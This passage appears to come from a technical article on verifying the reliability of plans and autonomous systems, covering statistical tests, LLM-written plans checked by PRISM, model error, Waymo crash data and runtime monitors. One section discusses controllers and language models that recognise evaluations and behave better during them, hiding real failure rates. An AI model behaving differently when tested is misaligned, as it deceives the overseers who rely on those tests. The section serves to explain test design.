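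Legay and colleagues point out that this bias grows with the number of schedulers, as the lowest and highest estimates drift towards 0 and 1 regardless of the true probabilities. They prevent this by running each scheduler enough times that all the estimates are likely to be accurate at once. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, one scheduler needs about 26,500 runs. With 4,000 schedulers, each scheduler needs about 68,000. They used 4,000 for each estimate in a model of a wireless network.

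Legay and colleagues also estimated the lowest probability that six tourists in a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states would meet within a time limit. Their estimates for two different limits were 0.496 and 0.745, compared with true values of 0.5 and 0.75. Both are slightly low, as selecting the lowest estimate would tend to make them, but they are within the allowed error of 0.01. The correction guarantees only that the estimates are accurate, not that the search found the best or worst scheduler. They describe how to give a confidence for the latter as an open problem.

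### Exact checks on plans written by language models

If a program can compute p exactly, repeated testing does not add to the risk. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, built such a loop, in which a language model writes plans and PRISM verifies them. Each plan is an ordered list of rules such as "make any move that brings the robot closer to the goal and cannot slip into the obstacle's path". The first rule that permits at least one action decides what the system may do. The rules refer to features such as "closer" and "risky" instead of particular positions, so the same list can work on many maps.

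In the main test, a robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 30 percent chance of slipping sideways. PRISM checks the rule list on a few small training maps. If the list fails, the language model receives the computed probabilities, some of the states where runs are most likely to go wrong, and the rule responsible. In one case, the computed chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The model then changed the rule that had caused the problem to forbid risky moves. After several rounds, a separate program tries small edits to the best lists.

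Arya and colleagues tried three language models on grids, Pac-Man and a model of a Mars rover's resource controller. They compared them with decision trees and policies trained by reinforcement learning. For the grids, the table gives the share of new maps on which PRISM verified each kind of controller. Some maps had obstacles in random places, and others followed a pattern such as rooms joined by doors.

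| Controller | Random maps | Patterned maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 68% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 60% |
| Decision trees using the same features | 58% | 60% |
| Decision trees using raw positions | 1% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 achieved the headline figure of about 90 percent, compared with at most 77 percent for the other methods. On the rover model, all three language models succeeded every time, but so did the decision trees using raw data. On the long Pac-Man games, no controller met the requirement. It was only slightly easier than the best result achievable at the shorter of the two test lengths.

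The details of the failures seem to have helped. On the random maps, restarting the language model from the original prompt verified 77 percent of new maps, compared with 91 percent when it received feedback, with about the same number of calls. The model's first answers achieved 76 percent, so restarting added almost nothing there.

Because the verifier has no sampling error, it needs no α, β or indifference region, and a rule list that misses the requirement fails no matter how many were checked before it. In one of the study's examples, a rule list reaches the goals in the right order with probability 0.793 and fails because the requirement is 0.8. A fixed-size test with 5 percent risks would need about 36,000 runs to distinguish failure probabilities of 0.200 and 0.207. PRISM limits numerical error by computing a lower and an upper bound on each probability, and a rule list passes only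 if the less favourable bound meets the requirement. Mistakes in translating the rules for PRISM are still possible, and Arya and colleagues used a second checker to look for them.

A rule list can still fit its training maps too closely. On the patterned maps, Claude Haiku 5.5's lists passed on every training map but on only 89 percent of the new ones. The system therefore checks a stored list on each new map before using it. This takes a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to generate a new list. If no list passes and the search for a new one fails, the system postpones the task by default. If the task can wait, this is safer than returning the best plan so far, as the 2003 loop does.

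Verification also guarantees only what the requirement specifies. On the grids, the robot has to reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7. A verified rule list may therefore have up to a 30 percent chance of a collision on a single leg. PRISM checks the three legs separately, so the chance of a collision somewhere on the trip can be higher. Arya and colleagues also assume that the model of each map is exact, including the 30 percent chance of slipping, and their guarantees hold only for that model.

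## When the simulated model differs from the world

The two risks, α and β, cover only errors that come from chance in the simulated runs, not mistakes in the model that generates them. The model gives the evasive-flight plan a failure probability of 2.4 percent, and a million simulated flights would estimate that number to within about 0.03 percentage points. But if real flights fail 10 percent of the time, the estimate is about 7.6 percentage points too low. Calculating p exactly would remove the sampling error but not the model's error.

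### One wrong assumption

In Younes and Musliner's model, a hit takes at least 120 time units and evasion takes 25 to 50 units to begin. The table shows the plan's failure probability within 200 units when only one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Threats appear twice as often | 3.9% |
| Evasion begins 10 units later (35 to 60) | 5.0% |
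| A hit is possible after 110 units | 5.5% |
| A hit is possible after 100 units | 10.1% |
| Evasion takes twice as long to begin (50 to 100) | 14.1% |

With the original numbers in the simulator, the sequential test accepts the plan more than 99.9 percent of the time. If hits can in fact come after 100 units, the verifier will almost always accept a plan that fails on one flight in ten, even though β is 5 percent.

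Bringing the earliest hit forward by 10 units, a change of only 8 percent, does more harm than doubling the number of threats. The plan depends on escaping before the hit, and the margin is small, so the engineers should measure those delays most carefully. They can also run the test with the least favourable values they consider plausible. If they think a hit might come as early as 110 units, they should simulate 110, and the sequential test would then accept the plan only about 17 percent of the time.

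Another precaution is to lower the test's upper limit from θ1 to θ1 − Δ, where Δ is the most by which the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one. The test then still guards against accepting a plan whose real failure probability is θ1 or more. With Δ = 0.02, the aircraft's upper limit would fall from 0.06 to 0.04. Δ has to come from real measurements, because simulation alone cannot show how far the simulated probability is from the real one.

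Searching for a plan makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select plans whose risk the simulator underestimates. Suppose that every candidate really fails 8 percent of the time, but that for one candidate in ten the simulated failure rate is only 4 percent. A set of 20 candidates has an 88 percent chance of including at least one such plan, and each such plan passes the test about 95 percent of the time. Fresh simulated runs would not expose the error, because they would repeat it.

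### Events and conditions the model leaves out

A model can also omit an event. Suppose the aircraft's engine fails once in 4,000 time units on average, but the model has no engine failures. The chance of losing the aircraft within 200 units is then about 7 percent, not the 2.4 percent estimated from the model. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call such gaps "unknown unknowns" and point out that people can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about. They expect the problem to be worst where a system works in a setting it was not designed for, where the environment changes over time, or where the system itself changes the environment.

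Real runs give some idea of how much the simulated model is missing. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a rule for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 real flights each produced one notable event, and 12 kinds of event occurred only once, the next flight has about a 1.2 percent chance of producing a new kind of event.

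Engineers try to limit surprises by defining an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. A system can still fail inside it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was offering freeway rides in five areas of the United States when three of its cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing similar incidents in May, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a safety record that counts only crashes would have missed them. (Kelety does not report whether Waymo had simulated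 such scenes. The cars may have failed in a situation that the company had modelled.)

Results from one place may not carry over to another either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in four cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small.

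The controller can change too. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more assertive. Miles driven before such an update are evidence about a different plan, and so are simulated runs completed before the planner revises a plan mid-test.

### Failures that come together

A model can have the right average failure probability and still misrepresent how often failures happen together. Cars that run the same software in the same situation tend to make the same mistake, as the three cars in the construction zone did. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the same San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) discuss the case in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*.

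Suppose the evasive-flight plan fails 1 percent of the time on ordinary days, but 29 percent of the time on the one day in 20 when the enemy uses a better radar. The average failure rate is still 2.4 percent. If ten aircraft fly on the same day and each fails independently at that average rate, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.15 percent. If all ten face the same radar, the chance is about 3 percent, or 20 times as high, although the expected number of losses is the same.

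Shared conditions also weaken a real-world test. Two hundred test flights on one ordinary day would suggest a failure probability of 1 percent and reveal nothing about the bad days. To detect the bad days, the verifier needs flights spread over many days, and the number of days matters more than the number of flights.

### Opponents and controllers that recognise a test

The aircraft model treats the radar threat as random, but an enemy can choose when to switch the radar on. If the threat always appears at time zero, the failure probability rises from 2.4 to 6.2 percent, above the upper limit of 6 percent. Any other moment in the first 50 units is equally bad, because every hit the plan allows would still come before the time limit. If the enemy can also slow the aircraft's reaction, so that evasion always takes the full 50 units to begin, the failure probability is about 15 percent. An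 enemy who controlled every delay could make the plan fail every time.

When an opponent can interfere with the plan, the model has to specify what the opponent controls. The verifier should take the worst case over those choices and average over everything else. Even then, an opponent may find a move that nobody listed. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A model of ordinary traffic would give that event a probability of almost zero.

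A controller can also invalidate a test by behaving differently during it. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015.

Such behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. A learned controller may pick up on regularities that exist only in the simulator, and language models can often tell an evaluation from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify transcripts as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though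 it won't necessarily do so.

Suppose a controller fails 20 percent of the time in real use, but recognises nine tests in ten as tests and never fails in those. It will fail in only 2 percent of its test runs. It would nearly always pass with the aircraft's settings, and more runs of the same kind would only confirm the 2 percent. The tester has to make the tests harder to recognise, or compare them with records of real use.

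### How small risks add up

A verifier judges a single execution, but a system may execute a plan many times. If the executions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N of them is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the chance of a hit is 2.4 percent per flight, the chance of at least one hit passes 50 percent after 29 flights and reaches 91 percent after 100. If the true chance per flight is 10.1 percent, because hits can come earlier than the model allows, the chance of at least one hit passes 50 percent after seven flights.

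Rare failures matter when a fleet is large. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. At that rate, a failure that occurs on one trip in a million happens about every two weeks. An operator who can accept at most a 1 percent chance of any failure over 10,000 executions must limit the failure probability per execution to about one in a million.

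### Acceptance tests in the real world

Real runs do not depend on the simulator's assumptions. For a system in continuous use, testers usually count miles or hours instead of runs. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in an exposure t is e^(−λt). If λ is the lowest unacceptable rate, keeping this chance at or below β gives the zero-failure rule in terms of exposure:

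t ≥ −ln β / λ.

For one event per 100 million miles and β = 0.05, the required distance with no events is 2.996 × 100 million, or about 300 million miles. Allowing one event raises the distance to about 474 million miles, and allowing two raises it to about 630 million.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*. They applied the formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

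More frequent events are easier to test for. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes tests based on *disengagements*, where the driving system detects a problem and a human has to take over. In the paper's main setting, the highest acceptable rate is 0.016 disengagements per vehicle per day, or about one in 13,000 miles, and vehicles with a rate of 0.013 or less should pass. Testers choose how many vehicle-days to run and how many disengagements to allow. They judge each choice by its total testing time, the overall probability of acceptance and two Bayesian risks. The consumer's risk is the chance that vehicles that pass are too unreliable, and the producer's risk is the chance that vehicles that fail are good enough.

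The prior comes from Waymo's test driving in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Zheng and colleagues capped the consumer's risk at 8.6 percent, then discarded every test that another test matched or beat on all the remaining criteria.

| Vehicle-days | Disengagements allowed | Producer's risk | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 10 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 965 | 15 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
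| 1,302 | 21 | 9.9% | 76.3% |

These tests are much weaker without the prior. At the limit of 0.016 disengagements a day, 1,302 vehicle-days produce an average of 20.8 disengagements, and vehicles pass about 57 percent of the time. The Bayesian risk is only 8.6 percent because Waymo's record already made such a high rate unlikely. Across all the tests explored, including some that almost any vehicle would pass, the consumer's risk never exceeded about 15 percent. By the normal approximation, holding both non-Bayesian risks to 5 percent would take about 17,400 vehicle-days.

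Zheng and colleagues also cover the case where the disengagement rate changes as engineers improve the system. One of their tests for this case runs five vehicles for 157 days each and allows 11 disengagements, with a consumer's risk of 12.6 percent. In either case, disengagements are only an indirect measure of danger, because a car that doesn't detect its own mistake may record none.

### The driverless record by late 2026

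By the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company, which is about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it puts the reduction at 95 percent, which Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives as 55 fewer crashes.

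These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,030 expected from human drivers, and about three serious crashes, compared with 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even for serious crashes, a 95 percent bound on the Poisson rate gives a reduction of at least 87 percent, if the human figure is right.

The human crash rate is harder to establish. Waymo adjusts it by 32 percent because drivers don't report every injury crash, according to Clubic. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Critics cited by Infobae object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Their objection weakens the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but not that Waymo's cars crash less often than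 the traffic around them.

The IIHS study provides an outside check. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of the 736 reported, according to ConsumerAffairs. Raw counts can therefore make Waymo look less safe relative to human drivers than it is. Infobae's figure of 797 Waymo crashes in six months, for example, comes from federal records that include any physical contact.

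Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would only rule out rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower would take 3 billion miles without a death. Waymo would need 15 years to drive that far at 50 million miles a quarter, the pace it reached in spring 2026.

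Other companies have much less evidence. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles, but it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Driving that distance without a fatality would rule out only fatality rates above 30 per 100 million miles.

Vehicle rules mostly don't set an acceptable failure rate. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a careful human driver that manufacturers can compare their systems with, as Thieme and colleagues describe. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but only as an indication, and manufacturers may use other measures.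 Demonstrating that rate with a failure-free test would take 30 million hours. California's freeway ban is based on a finding of "imminent hazard", which didn't require regulators to estimate a failure probability, and it lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Civil aviation has a much stricter safety target than road traffic, usually 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. By the formula above, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take 3 billion test hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying continuously.

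Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. One proposed solution was to have separate teams write their own versions of a program, so that one version's mistake would not matter. If two versions each fail once in 32,000 hours and fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. If only one failure in a thousand is common to both versions, the pair fails about 30 times as often as it would if failures were independent. Measuring how often they fail together is as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

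Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Start with a uniform prior on the failure rate λ. After t hours without a failure, the posterior density is te^(−λt), and the chance of surviving another s hours is

∫ te^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half. A thousand trouble-free hours therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will be trouble-free, and fall far short of supporting a claim about a billion hours. Anyone confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of feasible length must have been nearly as confident before it.

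### Prior evidence, and simulation combined with real runs

Leahy and colleagues note that collecting enough data to check a limit of one accident per million hours would mean fielding unverified systems for a long time. The usual engineering alternative, they write, is to work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole system to meet its limit. Engineers can test a part far more often than a complete vehicle. Combining the results still relies on an argument about how the parts interact, and Leahy and colleagues write that the approach has to evolve for systems that interpret their surroundings and plan for themselves.

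*Conservative Bayesian inference* makes use of such prior evidence without requiring a full prior distribution. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to road testing in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability π that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal g. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a failure-free record and a limit of λ1, that prior puts probability π exactly at g and the rest just above λ1. The probability that the rate is acceptable after an exposure t is then at least

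πe^(−gt) / [πe^(−gt) + (1 − π)e^(−λ1t)].

If the limit is one event per 100 million miles and the goal is ten times lower, an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the system meets the goal needs about 83 million failure-free miles to be 95 percent sure that it meets the limit. An assessor who is 50 percent sure of the goal needs 327 million, and one who is 10 percent sure needs 571 million. So the method helps assessors with strong prior evidence, but they have to show that the evidence justifies their confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies to extreme targets, because an assessor would need to justify being 90 percent sure of a rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

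Simulated runs can also reduce the number of real ones. Engineers can record the disturbances in each real flight and replay them in the simulator. The real failure probability equals the simulated one plus the average difference between the paired results. Many simulated runs can give the simulated probability almost exactly, so the real flights only have to estimate the difference. If the two results disagree in 1 percent of pairs, 300 real flights give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Without the simulator, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and reducing it to 0.6 would take more than twice as many flights.

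Comparing paired simulated and real flights works less well for rare failures. If 300 pairs show no disagreements, the simulator could still be wrong on up to 1 percent of flights, at 95 percent confidence. Adding that margin to a simulated failure probability of one in a million gives a bound of about 1 percent on the real failure probability.

Engineers can learn more from real flights by using them to check the model's inputs, because every evasion provides a delay to measure, whether or not the aircraft is hit. If 59 evasions all begin within 50 units, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent take longer. They can then make 5 percent of the simulated evasions begin later than that and see how much the results change.

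### Monitoring a plan after acceptance

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the system while it executes a plan and triggers a fallback when the system nears a dangerous state. Gleirscher (2019) surveys such monitors in *Risk Structures*. In one approach he describes, engineers divide the system's states into safe, warning and catastrophic, and a program searches for the shortest intervention that returns the system from each warning state to a safe one.

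For the aircraft, a warning state might be "still under threat after 110 units", which comes 10 units before the earliest hit in the model. If the aircraft then releases decoys that prevent nine hits in ten, the failure probability falls from 2.4 to 0.24 percent, because every failed run passes through the warning state. The warning state also produces many false alarms. About 55 percent of threats last longer than 110 units, but only 6.2 percent would end in a hit, so the aircraft may use up its decoys when it doesn't need them.

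A monitor can also have the same errors as the model. If hits are possible after 100 units, more than half of them happen before the monitor reacts, and the failure probability falls only from 10.1 percent to about 6 percent.

The operator should therefore monitor the model's assumptions as well as the danger. One way is to count failures in service and calculate a likelihood ratio comparing a higher failure probability with the accepted one. If these probabilities are 10 and 2.4 percent, and an alarm is raised when the ratio reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 percent. But if the true probability is 10 percent, the alarm takes roughly 50 flights, about five of which end in a hit. Timing the manoeuvres can reveal the error much sooner. If evasion really takes 50 to 100 units to begin, timing the first manoeuvre is enough to contradict the model,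 even if no flight has ended in a hit.

A monitor can detect a problem without identifying the right response. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Stopping is not always safe, as the robotaxis that blocked the San Francisco street showed.

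Handing control to a person can fail as well. Thieme and colleagues recall the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but predicted her path wrongly and did not slow down. The operator who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. The fallback is also a plan with a failure probability, so it needs its own test, with runs that start from the states in which the monitor would trigger it.
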